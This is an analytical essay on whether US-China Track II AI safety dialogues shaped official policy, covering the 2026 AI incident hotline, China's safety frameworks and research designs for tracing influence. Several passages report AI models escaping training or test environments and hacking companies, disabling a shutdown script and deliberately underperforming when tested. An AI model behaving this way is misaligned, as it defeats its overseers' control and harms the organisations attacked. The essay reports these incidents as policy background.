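Many people had already thought of a hotline. When Trump visited Beijing in May, policy experts were already recommending one for use in an AI crisis, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks*. In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS scientists had asked for agreements between national safety authorities on preparing for emergencies, a similar but much more elaborate idea. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is also well known in the field. An official who wanted to reduce the risk of an AI accident between two nuclear powers would hardly need a dialogue to think of a hotline.

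The wording of the announcements also doesn't show whether unofficial talks produced these steps. The most distinctive phrase in the American announcement, "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI, so if it is evidence of anyone's influence, it is evidence of his. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the phrase, but Xinhua's announcement used "artificial intelligence".

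The best candidate for an unofficial contribution is a visit to China around the end of April. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how its authors travelled there as researchers and policy practitioners, with no government role, to make the American case about loss of control over AI. The US and Chinese leaders met in Beijing two weeks after the trip. Steven Kelly works at the Institute for Security and Technology, which has a project on crisis communications between governments, so he would have been a natural person to suggest a hotline.

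The timing of the visit fits, but AI was on the summit's agenda anyway, and the three Americans say their subject was loss of control, not a hotline. Kelly doesn't seem to have had inside knowledge of the September agreement. On 25 September, a few hours before the White House published its announcement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That was arguably still correct, since a fact sheet is not a formal agreement, but it suggests that they were following the talks from outside.

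#### Incidents and the diplomatic calendar

The agreement came in two stages. Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that in May the leaders agreed only that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. The incident line followed in September, so an explanation of one stage may not explain the other.

Mythos may have contributed to the first. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argued that security concerns about the model were a reason to start government talks that month. As with the London dialogue, experts and officials were probably responding to the same news.

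Several alarming events happened between the two summits. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also went beyond the limits of their safety tests. Moonshot's case showed that the problem was not confined to American companies, so each government had a reason to want warnings from the other.

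These incidents explain the hotline better than the experts' advice does. Experts were already recommending a hotline in May, when governments did not announce one. By September, models had escaped from several laboratories, while the experts' advice had hardly changed.

The timing of Xi's state visit is another explanation. The visit had been planned for months, and in July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials expected to discuss AI before he arrived. Governments like to have something to announce at the end of a state visit. An alert line was convenient because it would not slow American companies down, and Trump had rejected calls to do that. Even if the summer had been quiet, the two sides might have announced the same thing.

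Officials were also hearing warnings from people with better access than most Track II participants. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, and both were due to attend the state dinner for Xi.

#### A think tank's advice that came true

One could easily claim that *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) influenced the September agreement. The paper, published by Brookings in July, advised the governments to keep their dialogue modest, exchange technical best practices, and leave out export controls. Two months later, the American negotiators left out chip controls. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according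 to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

That match is closer than any between an IDAIS statement and the incident line, but it may still be a coincidence. Two experienced analysts recommended what they thought Washington and Beijing were likely to accept, and the negotiators, who faced the same limits, may have reached the same conclusion independently. If this match isn't enough to credit an essay on a public website with influencing policy, a looser one isn't enough to credit a dialogue.

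Unlike an essay, a dialogue lets Chinese and American experts discuss a proposal together and tell their own governments how the other side reacted. I think this is the best reason to expect that unofficial talks helped. China agreed to the line within days of the American proposal becoming public, which would be easier if its officials had already thought about the idea and knew that the Americans meant it. But He and Bessent had their own talks, and private official contacts could have prepared Chinese officials just as well, so the quick agreement doesn't show whether unofficial talks played a part.

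#### What has followed

By 17 November the governments had not said who would staff the line, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack, and Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

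A dialogue could have a more visible effect in these gaps. A hotline is too obvious an idea to be evidence of influence, but a definition of a reportable incident, with a particular damage threshold and warning deadline, could be. If the governments eventually publish rules that share such details with an earlier Track II paper, researchers can try to trace whether the details came from it. It would help if the people now working on those definitions dated their drafts and recorded which officials received them.

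## Did China's official interest in AI safety come from the dialogues?

China's official interest in AI safety probably didn't begin with the dialogues. In 2021, two years before IDAIS first met, an expert committee advising a Chinese ministry called for AI to stay under human control. The dialogues may still have helped Chinese experts who held that view get their leaders to listen. That is much harder to check, because some of the same people attend the dialogues, advise the state and write the research that officials read.

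### Carnegie's account

Two Carnegie Endowment studies describe how concern about AI safety spread in China. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) finds that prominent Chinese scientists began discussing it publicly around 2020. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its start to a small group of technical experts in the late 2010s.

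The discussion grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023, Chinese academics and business leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. In October, Andrew Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists signed the Ditchley statement. Two weeks after the Ditchley meeting, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, attended the Bletchley summit, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

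Britain and the United States also announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and some well-connected Chinese advisers wanted China to have one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark raised it. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then presented themselves as the national institute. The advisers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, on the sidelines of a summit in Paris.

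CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI and research groups under the industry ministry. It mainly represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote about it, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

The organisation is less impressive than the people behind it. Yao, who helped found IDAIS, has received a public letter from Xi Jinping praising his scientific work. Xue Lan, who signed two IDAIS statements, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, another signatory, sits on a national committee for AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Tsinghua centre behind the talks with Brookings.

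Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. Sheehan relied mainly on research papers, speeches and official texts. These sources are better evidence of who said what and when than of why the leadership acted.

Oliver Guest, Scott Singer and Karson Elmgren, who wrote the 2025 study, all have first-hand knowledge of the dialogues. Guest co-wrote the handbook for organisers with Fynn Heide, Singer convenes Track II meetings between American and Chinese experts, and Elmgren later travelled to China to make the case about loss of control. They are fairly restrained in crediting the dialogues, though their involvement might lead one to expect more generosity. They think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a part in global discussions.

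### What four explanations predict

If China's official interest in AI safety came from the dialogues, concern about AI safety should be rare in Chinese texts before October 2023, and later official texts should repeat details from the dialogue statements.

Chinese experts may instead have used foreign meetings to support views they already held. If so, we should find that they expressed those views in China before the meetings, and that the dialogue statements include some of their own ideas.

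Official concern about AI safety could also have grown out of the party's interest in security and control. If so, officials would have talked about controllable AI before scientists warned them of a catastrophe, and they would enforce rules mainly against whatever threatens the party.

Finally, if China was reacting to the technology and to foreign institutions, new official language should appear after model releases, accidents and the founding of new institutes, whether or not the scientists had recently held a dialogue.

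More than one of these explanations can be true. An expert may have held a view for years and found that ministers became interested only after ChatGPT was released.

### When loss of control entered Chinese texts

Loss of human control is a good idea to trace because it appears in Chinese expert writing, dialogue statements and official texts.

Most of the official texts come from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under China's internet regulator. Its texts include *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) and the framework's latest revision, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the framework's 2025 revision and other recent steps.

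| Date | Source | What it says about control |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Expert: Fang Binxing | AI that defends a "right to survive" could fight human beings |
| 2021 | Experts: Gao Wen and co-authors | An intelligence explosion would be catastrophic without countermeasures |
| September 2021 | Official: science ministry's expert committee | AI should always be under human control |
| October 2023 | Official: Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control |
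| 31 October 2023 | Dialogue: Ditchley | AI might escape human control |
| 29 February 2024 | Official: TC260's safety requirements | Companies should be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself and modify itself |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Dialogue: Beijing | AI must not copy or improve itself without human approval |
| 6–8 September 2024 | Dialogue: Venice | Loss of human control could be catastrophic |
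| 9 September 2024 | Official: Framework 1.0 | AI might copy itself, seek power and try to seize control |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Dialogue: Shanghai | AI systems already undermine their creators' control |
| September 2025 | Official: Framework 2.0 | Preventing loss of control becomes a principle of governance |
| May 2026 | Official: guidelines on AI agents | Agents pose a risk of "operational loss of control" |
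| July 2026 | Official: Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should always remain under human control |
| September 2026 | Official: Framework 3.0 | Self-improving AI might outrun human foresight and control |

The earliest entry comes from *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, a 2024 collection of statements by American and Chinese experts and officials. The search for statements began with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence and expanded to terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". It was not systematic, so it can't show how many Chinese experts were worried. But the collection contains some genuine early examples, and a researcher needs only one to date an idea.

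Fang runs a national laboratory for network security. Gao directs a major AI laboratory and sits on several government advisory bodies. In 2024 Sheehan described him as the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. Gao could therefore reach top party leaders without a foreign dialogue, but he may not have used that access to warn about catastrophe. In July 2024 he still described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility.

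The idea may well still have come from abroad, through books, papers and people who had worked there, before IDAIS existed. As Sheehan points out, researchers outside China had long debated arguments like those in Gao's paper. Gao and his co-authors probably learned at least some of them from foreign work, and Yao had spent thirty years at American universities.

### A slogan with a domestic history

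The official wording is easier to trace than the fear behind it. Xue Lan chaired the committee that asked in 2021 to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and Xi's 2023 initiative used almost the same words. Xi launched it a few weeks before Bletchley and before the scientists' Ditchley statement came out, so that statement can't have been the source. Xi repeated the wording in 2026, and Framework 3.0 used it two months later.

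Framework 3.0 also repeats language from the party's leadership. The official summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The framework's principle on preventing loss of control lists the same three things in the same order, so its drafters clearly took some of their wording from the party. This leaves open whether the party's leaders had drawn on anyone else.

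But a slogan about human control can mean several things. Party leaders had wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" for years, and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and the state's own authority over the technology. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a foreign reader can easily mistake a reference to censorship or protection from hackers for one to AI safety. A call for human control is therefore weaker evidence of concern about runaway AI than a description of AI copying itself or deceiving people.

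### The missing sentence of October 2023

On 29 February 2024, TC260 published rules for companies that offer chatbots and similar services. In one sentence, it tells them to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy and modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons.

That covers the subjects of four of the five red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing, leaving out only the pursuit of power. But the scientists met on 10 and 11 March, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, ten days after the committee had published, so the Beijing statement can't have been the committee's source.

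The Ditchley dialogue might have influenced the sentence. It does not appear in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), released on 11 October 2023, a week before the scientists met at Ditchley. Somebody added it during the next four and a half months. That timing is consistent with influence from Ditchley, but the same period includes Bletchley and the first version of the scientists' paper on extreme risks, which Yao and Xue co-wrote. The Ditchley statement listed no red lines, so it did not supply the committee's list. If the dialogue contributed, it was probably through conversation.

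The committee named 60 main drafters, and Yao, Xue, Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang are not among them. But Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu were among the organisations that helped with the drafting, and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement less than two weeks later. He could have taken ideas from the committee to the dialogue as easily as in the other direction, so the credits don't settle whether the dialogues influenced the committee.

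In May 2024 the authorities published a draft of a more authoritative national standard based on the same rules, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The draft omitted the sentence and did not mention long-term risks. This is surprising if the Beijing dialogue had made officials more worried in March. But the drafters may have thought that a vague instruction to be cautious didn't belong in a formal standard, since nobody could test whether a company had followed it.

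### The three frameworks

Framework 1.0 is the best remaining evidence for the import explanation. It came out six months after the Beijing meeting and adds AI that seeks power, the one subject missing from the February rules. Senior officials had heard the scientists' warning about this in March, so the dialogue could have influenced the framework.

Other details fit less well. The framework also warns that AI might become self-aware, which is not on the scientists' list. The framework's drafters wrote that they were putting Xi's 2023 initiative into practice, and they listed the danger under "ethical risks", next to discrimination and the disruption of traditional society. Power-seeking was a standard theme in AI safety writing, so someone who had read any of that literature could have added it. The Venice dialogue is an even less likely source, because it ended the day before the framework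 appeared.

The 2025 revision gave the danger more weight. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix that puts human control first and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The Ditchley signatories had asked for rapid shutdown procedures in 2023, but switching off a dangerous machine is such an obvious idea that the similarity doesn't show the revision borrowed it from them.

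The revision appeared less than two months after the Shanghai dialogue. A broad coalition of laboratories, universities, companies and technical agencies backed it, and the Politburo had held its study session in April. The Shanghai scientists could have influenced the final wording, but the document would almost certainly have existed without them.

Sheehan and Singer also think the framework was not mainly for foreign readers. The regulator released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the following week, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. None of the three versions is binding, but regulators and companies are likely to use them as a benchmark. The law scholar Wen Yuheng says this of the latest version in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

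### The party's own reasons

The Chinese state did not need scientists to tell it to control AI. Its 2021 and 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes dealt with what people see online. The February 2024 standard for generative AI lists 31 risks in training data and chatbot answers, and it requires companies to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal and unhealthy information". It sets no test for deception or self-copying by AI. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* concludes that political censorship is the "bottom line" of the standard.

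That supports Kalish's finding that the Chinese government put ideological conformity and national security first. It also suggests why the scientists' warning was easy to accept. Sheehan and Singer list the risk that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's", among the party's fears. Leaders who already dislike anything outside their control can object to AI that ignores orders without joining the AI safety movement.

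Chinese scholars can also reach worst-case thinking through security doctrine. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI disaster and proposes safety thresholds and worst-case planning. Weng was a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains officials, and wrote the article as part of a state-funded project on national security law. The argument starts from the party's "bottom-line thinking" about security and does not need a foreign dialogue to explain it, though a single article does not prove what leaders think.

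Worry about subversion, hackers and foreign suppliers would not by itself lead a committee to write about AI that copies itself and tries to take control from humans. Experts who knew the AI safety literature probably supplied those details.

### Reacting to machines and to foreigners

Developments in AI explain the timing of some changes better than anything else does. Chinese experts spoke about the danger far more often after ChatGPT, and China's guidelines on AI agents followed the spread of agents. Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real computer systems. The last of these happened in July 2026, two months before the framework was published, and its drafters didn't need a dialogue to draw their attention to it.

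Security rivalry with the United States gave officials another reason to worry about AI. The Straits Times reports that the day before the framework came out, state security minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The two governments were also about to agree on their alert line for AI incidents.

CnAISDA looks even more like a reaction to events abroad. The advisers began pushing for it after Britain and America had created institutes, and, like Canada, France and India, they chose a network of existing organisations. The language of the dialogues is also most visible in CnAISDA, which called for scientific consensus on "red lines" in the document it presented at its launch. Yao and Xue had signed IDAIS's red lines eleven months earlier, so some of the wording may well have come from there.

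The English version of that document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could threaten human existence, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. The association's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Its founders evidently adapted their message for foreigners, which is sensible diplomacy but makes the English text a poor guide to what Chinese officials had accepted.

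### Which explanation survives

The strong version of the claim that China's official interest in AI safety came from the dialogues is wrong. Chinese experts were writing about the fear of losing control of AI by 2020, the official slogan dates from 2021, and the early document that matches a dialogue meeting in the most detail was published before that meeting.

Domestic experts with foreign connections are the best explanation for the content. They had made the argument in China before they made it at dialogues, and at least one idea seems to have spread from China to them. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published a report on AI safety as a global public good, with Xue as lead drafter. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Xue attended the Venice dialogue that September. The dialogue's statement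 called AI safety a global public good in its title. Economists have used the term for decades, so the match is not conclusive, but if similar phrases count as influence, this one should count as Chinese influence on IDAIS.

The Chinese experts were not just repeating their foreign colleagues' views. At the launch of CnAISDA, Fu Ying publicly disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open-source AI. Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic, while Fu argued that openness makes problems easier to find.

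These experts alone could not have persuaded the government to act. The party's interest in control made it receptive, and new models and foreign institutes gave it reasons to act at particular times. Even so, the government has not adopted the experts' whole outlook. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable.

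The dialogues may still have had a more modest influence. Yao's warnings may have carried more weight in Beijing because Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed them too, and officials who met the group in March 2024 may have concluded that the subject was respectable. Ya-Qin Zhang's claim that China's government uses IDAIS statements as a reference could be true in this sense. The timing is consistent with such an influence, since the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety four months after the meeting. But the passage containing that call also covers natural disasters, food safety and biosecurity. An official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, and it is not clear that the committee had runaway AI in mind.

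### Closed records

Most of the records that could test the modest claim are inside the Chinese state. The party published a summary of the April 2025 study session, but outsiders can't see what Politburo members asked or which papers they had read. No public record shows what the officials who met the IDAIS scientists in March 2024 reported to their superiors. Fu Ying says that CnAISDA has government support, but Singer and colleagues can only suggest that it may have come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning body.

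Interviews fill some of these gaps, but the people most willing to talk to foreign researchers are likely to be internationally connected advisers, who have reason to think their own efforts mattered. Officials who ignored them, or who wanted the same policy for other reasons, are harder to reach. The explanations scholars publish on the regulator's website have a similar weakness, because they appear after the decision. Hong Yanqing, who wrote one for the 2025 framework, also helped draft the February 2024 rules, so he may know how the sentence about deception and self-copying got in. The committee's file of comments on the October 2023 draft would be an even better source, since it could show who proposed the sentence and when.

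## What evidence could separate influence from convergence?

To separate influence from convergence, a researcher needs a comparison case with the same common cause but without the dialogue. It could be an idea that experts supported but the scientists left out of their statement, or a government that heard the same news but had nobody at the meeting. If policymakers adopt the omitted idea just as readily, or the absent government adopts the same policies just as readily, the common cause is enough to explain the match between the dialogue and policy. Nobody seems to have run such a test on the AI safety dialogues, but researchers have run similar ones on judges, mayors and academics.

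### Ideas that the scientists left out

The easiest test is to take the ideas that were current among experts before a dialogue and check whether official texts adopted the ones in the dialogue statement more often than the ones left out.

A survey that Guest and colleagues discuss in their handbook supplies a suitable list of practices for the Ditchley meeting of October 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how far 51 experts, surveyed in spring 2023, agreed with 50 practices for leading AI laboratories, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A researcher can use the average scores to pair practices that had similar support.

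| In the Ditchley statement | Score | Left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of models | 1.8 | Restrictions on how customers use a model | 1.8 |
| Reporting of safety incidents | 1.7 | Internal review of research before publication | 1.7 |
| Registration with the state | 1.1 | Treating internal use of a model like a public release | 1.0 |

Influence would be more likely if official texts published after October 2023 adopted the ideas on the left clearly more often than the ideas paired with them, and earlier texts did not.

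Shalizi and Thomas point to a study that uses the same logic, in which Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis examined whether a wife's death shortens her husband's life. Married people tend to resemble each other, so a husband and wife might die close together anyway. Elwert and Christakis therefore also looked at former wives, who resemble the man in similar ways but whose deaths should affect him less. Any link between his death and a former wife's shows how much of the apparent effect comes from resemblance alone.

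Ideas left out of the statement are a less reliable comparison than former wives. The scientists may have chosen proposals they thought governments would accept, and those would then do better even if no official read the statement. The scientists were also writing mainly for governments, while the survey asked what companies should do. The survey scores are bunched together, with a majority of respondents agreeing with each of 49 of the 50 practices, so small differences in score mean little. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they knew when selecting respondents.

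The test could also miss real influence. If a dialogue makes the whole subject of extreme risk respectable, officials may become more willing to adopt the ideas it left out too, and the two groups will look alike.

Later dialogues, such as the Shanghai and London meetings, need a more recent list. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) could provide one. It reports a survey of 76 experts in fields that include weapons risks and discrimination as well as AI safety. However, three dialogues had already taken place by the time of the survey and could have affected the answers.

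### Governments with nobody in the room

Researchers could also compare governments or agencies whose advisers attended a dialogue with similar ones whose advisers did not, looking at both groups before and after the meeting.

The best model for separating influence from convergence is a study of American judges. Between 1976 and 1998, almost half of US federal judges took the Manne Economics Institute's two-week economics course, which business and conservative foundations helped to fund. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, allowing for what was happening on the same court in the same year. Simply comparing attendees with other judges would have been weak evidence of influence, because judges who already liked free markets may have been keener to go. The course usually had more applicants than places and admitted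 them in order of application, which made it harder for judges to choose when they attended.

After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often and were more likely to send offenders to prison. Ash and colleagues concede that they can't completely rule out selection in the timing of attendance.

Suppose that agencies with an adviser at a dialogue had adopted an average of three of its ten proposals beforehand and six a year later, while similar agencies without an adviser there went from two to four. The first group's average rose by three and the second's by two, so the estimated effect is one proposal. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups and any change that affected both equally. Influence would be more likely if the gap began to widen only after the dialogue.

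The main danger is that the groups were already diverging. Organisers invite well-connected people, and an agency that is becoming worried about AI is more likely to let someone attend. News may also affect the groups unequally. Britain tested Mythos itself, for example, so its agencies would probably have reacted more strongly than most even without the London dialogue.

Dialogue statements are also public, so an agency that sent nobody can still read them. This makes the groups more alike and hides some of the effect. The design is therefore better at detecting what people learned by attending than what they learned from the statements.

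### Details recorded at the meeting

Organisers could make their influence much easier to trace by recording which details first arose at a dialogue. They would ask participants to submit proposals in advance, have a note-taker mark anything new, and deposit the dated list with a third party. To keep the list secret, they could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone check later that the file is unchanged.

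Researchers can compare the details on the list with those that participants brought with them. If an official text later includes several items from the list, and searches find no earlier source, influence is likely. The list also fixes in advance what counts as a success, so organisers can't search years of official documents for whatever happens to match.

A dialogue could go further and choose some details at random. If the participants think any deadline between 60 and 80 hours would be fine for reporting an AI incident, they could draw a number from that range, say 67, and recommend it. Few drafters would arrive at 67 hours independently, so finding it in a later policy would be strong evidence of the dialogue's influence.

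The method's weakness is that negotiators would probably round the figure to 72. Participants might also forget to submit an idea they already had, or hold it back to present at the meeting, and anyone using the list would then credit the dialogue with an idea it did not produce. Even a perfect trace would show only that the dialogue affected the deadline, not that it led to the reporting scheme.

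### Drafts, and the people who wrote them

Drafts and minutes let a researcher compare an official text before and after a dialogue's conclusions reached the office that wrote it, much as archives have helped historians of the ABM Treaty. If the later draft had a new clause with a note citing a report of the dialogue, that would favour influence over convergence.

Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, especially interviews with drafters who did not attend the meeting and so have less reason to defend it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach in Brazil for *How Research Affects Policy*. They invited randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about research on a simple policy, sending taxpayers reminder letters. Between 15 and 24 months later, they surveyed municipal officials, typically in the finance department, to find out whether the municipalities were sending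 the letters. The session had changed the beliefs of tax officials as well as mayors.

An interviewer who begins by asking drafters whether IDAIS influenced a clause will get more polite agreement than one who begins by asking where the clause came from. Interviewers should also ask about clauses that match nothing in any dialogue statement. If drafters trace both the matching and non-matching clauses to the same few advisers, that favours convergence. If they name a dialogue unprompted only for the matching clauses, and a dated draft supports their account, that favours influence.

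Drafters may not know that an adviser picked up an idea at a dialogue, so a researcher would have to interview the advisers too. Governments can also choose which drafts to release, and an official who wants credit for an idea has little reason to release a draft that shows where the idea came from.

### Cancelled meetings and refused visas

Chance sometimes keeps people from a meeting they had planned to attend. Comparing them with those who attended avoids the problem that attendance usually reflects interest.

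In 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice. *Lost in the Storm*, by the economists Campos, Leon and McQuillin, uses the already published programme to identify who would have attended. It compares later collaborations among these people with collaborations in other years and among participants in a similar conference that did take place. The cancellation made participants 16% less likely to write a paper with someone else on the programme, and the drop was in collaborations between people from different institutions.

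The lost papers support Mai'a Cross's view that meetings strengthen expert communities, because work with colleagues at the same institution would not have replaced them. But evidence that meetings lead to joint papers doesn't show that they change government policy.

A scientist might miss a dialogue for reasons unrelated to policy, such as illness or a missed flight. If governments advised by these absent scientists later adopted fewer of the dialogue's proposals than governments whose advisers attended, that would favour influence. Visa refusals are more common but less useful as evidence, because governments refuse more visas when relations are bad, and bad relations also affect policy. Absent scientists may also join by video or read the dialogue's statement, which would weaken the comparison.

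Organisers can create some random variation themselves. Campos and colleagues mention an experiment at Harvard Medical School that randomly assigned researchers to small brainstorming sessions. Researchers were 75% more likely to apply for a grant with someone from the same room than with someone from a different room. Dialogues already use working groups, so organisers could assign participants to them at random and see whether they later promote their own group's ideas more than other groups' ideas.

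Even if organisers could assign whole governments to dialogues at random, there are probably too few governments to detect an effect as large as the one in Brazil. There, 32% of municipalities in the comparison group already used reminder letters, and attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. A researcher would need about 360 governments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual level of statistical significance, and the United Nations has only 193 members.

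### A dataset with one row per idea

A small team could build most of the dataset for the first test from public documents. Each row would cover one idea, including ideas that no dialogue adopted.

| Column | What the team would record |
|---|---|
| Idea | One sentence, with any unusual detail copied exactly |
| First appearance | The earliest dated source, and who wrote it |
| Expert support | A survey score or count of earlier papers, from before the dialogue |
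| Dialogue | The statement that includes the idea and its date, or "none" |
| Signatories | Those who held official or advisory posts at the time |
| Other routes | Reports, open letters and news events that could have carried the idea |
| Adoption | For each official text: present, absent or uncertain, with its date and legal force |

AGORA, an online archive of AI governance texts, already holds much of the raw material, including the statement that IDAIS published after the Venice meeting. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) relies on a project that sorted more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from the archive. FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists participants with their posts and the statements they signed.

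The adoption column would take the most work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for it. Five researchers collected and coded AI rules in less than eight weeks. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a fixed search found nothing and an outside expert named no further document. Otherwise they marked the coverage as uncertain. A study of influence needs the same care, but it can't simply reuse their dataset, which leaves out China, the United States and national security.

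Their findings also show why the adoption column needs more than a yes or no. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Prohibitions dealt with what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. The Beijing red lines are mostly about what systems do or can do, so a coder who counted every prohibition on a similar subject as a match would greatly overstate how widely the red lines were adopted.

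The people who code the official texts should not know what the study is testing. One group would compile the ideas and fill in the dialogue columns. A second group would receive the ideas in random order, without names, and look for them in the official texts. Two coders would read each text separately, and the team would publish how often they disagreed.

In a field this small, such coders are hard to find. The twenty-jurisdiction study has a co-author at The Future Society, which helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and the study takes its definition of a red line from that campaign. This is reasonable in a survey of laws, but in a test of influence, coders who know the campaign's proposals might see them where they aren't. Law students with no background in AI safety would be a better choice. Schwab and colleagues used AI models to help extract provisions, which would save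 time here too, but the models' training data probably includes the IDAIS statements.

The team could detect only large effects with this dataset. Suppose half of the well-supported ideas reach official texts without a dialogue. The team would need about 385 ideas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a dialogue raised this share to 60%, or about 90 in each group if it raised the share to 70%. The five IDAIS statements probably contain only a few dozen distinct proposals, so the team would have to include other dialogues to detect smaller effects.

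### How strong would the common cause have to be?

Even after adjusting for expert support, a researcher will have missed some common causes. The E-value measures how strong those would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced it for medical studies. It uses the risk ratio, *RR*, which here is the share of dialogue ideas that reach official texts divided by the share of other ideas that do:

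E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

In the earlier invented example, where the dialogue had no effect, the ratio is about 3.6 and the E-value about 6.6. So a common cause could explain the whole difference if it was 6.6 times as frequent among the dialogue's ideas as among the others and made an idea 6.6 times as likely to reach an official text.

The two links need not be equally strong. If *a* is the first ratio and *b* the second, the most that the common cause can inflate the result is

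*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

In the invented example, ideas current among experts were about 5.5 times as common on the dialogue's list as off it, and ten times as likely as other ideas to be adopted. The formula gives 3.8, slightly more than the observed ratio of 3.6, so this common cause alone could explain the observed ratio.

An E-value of 6.6 would be reassuring in medicine. VanderWeele and Ding give the example of a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk, which gives an E-value of 7.2. The study had not adjusted for smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, it could reduce the ratio to about 2.4 but not to 1. VanderWeele and Ding note that twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in medicine and social science, and a factor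 linked that strongly to both the exposure and the outcome is rarer still.

The reasoning goes back to a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so any hidden trait that explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could find such a trait. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) extended this kind of argument to hidden causes of any form or number.

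For AI dialogues, a single tight community is an obvious candidate for the shared cause. Ideas it has never discussed have almost no chance of entering either text, which makes the ratios very large. Chances that close to zero are rare with a factor such as smoking. An E-value of 6.6 is therefore much weaker evidence against a shared cause here than in a study of infant feeding.

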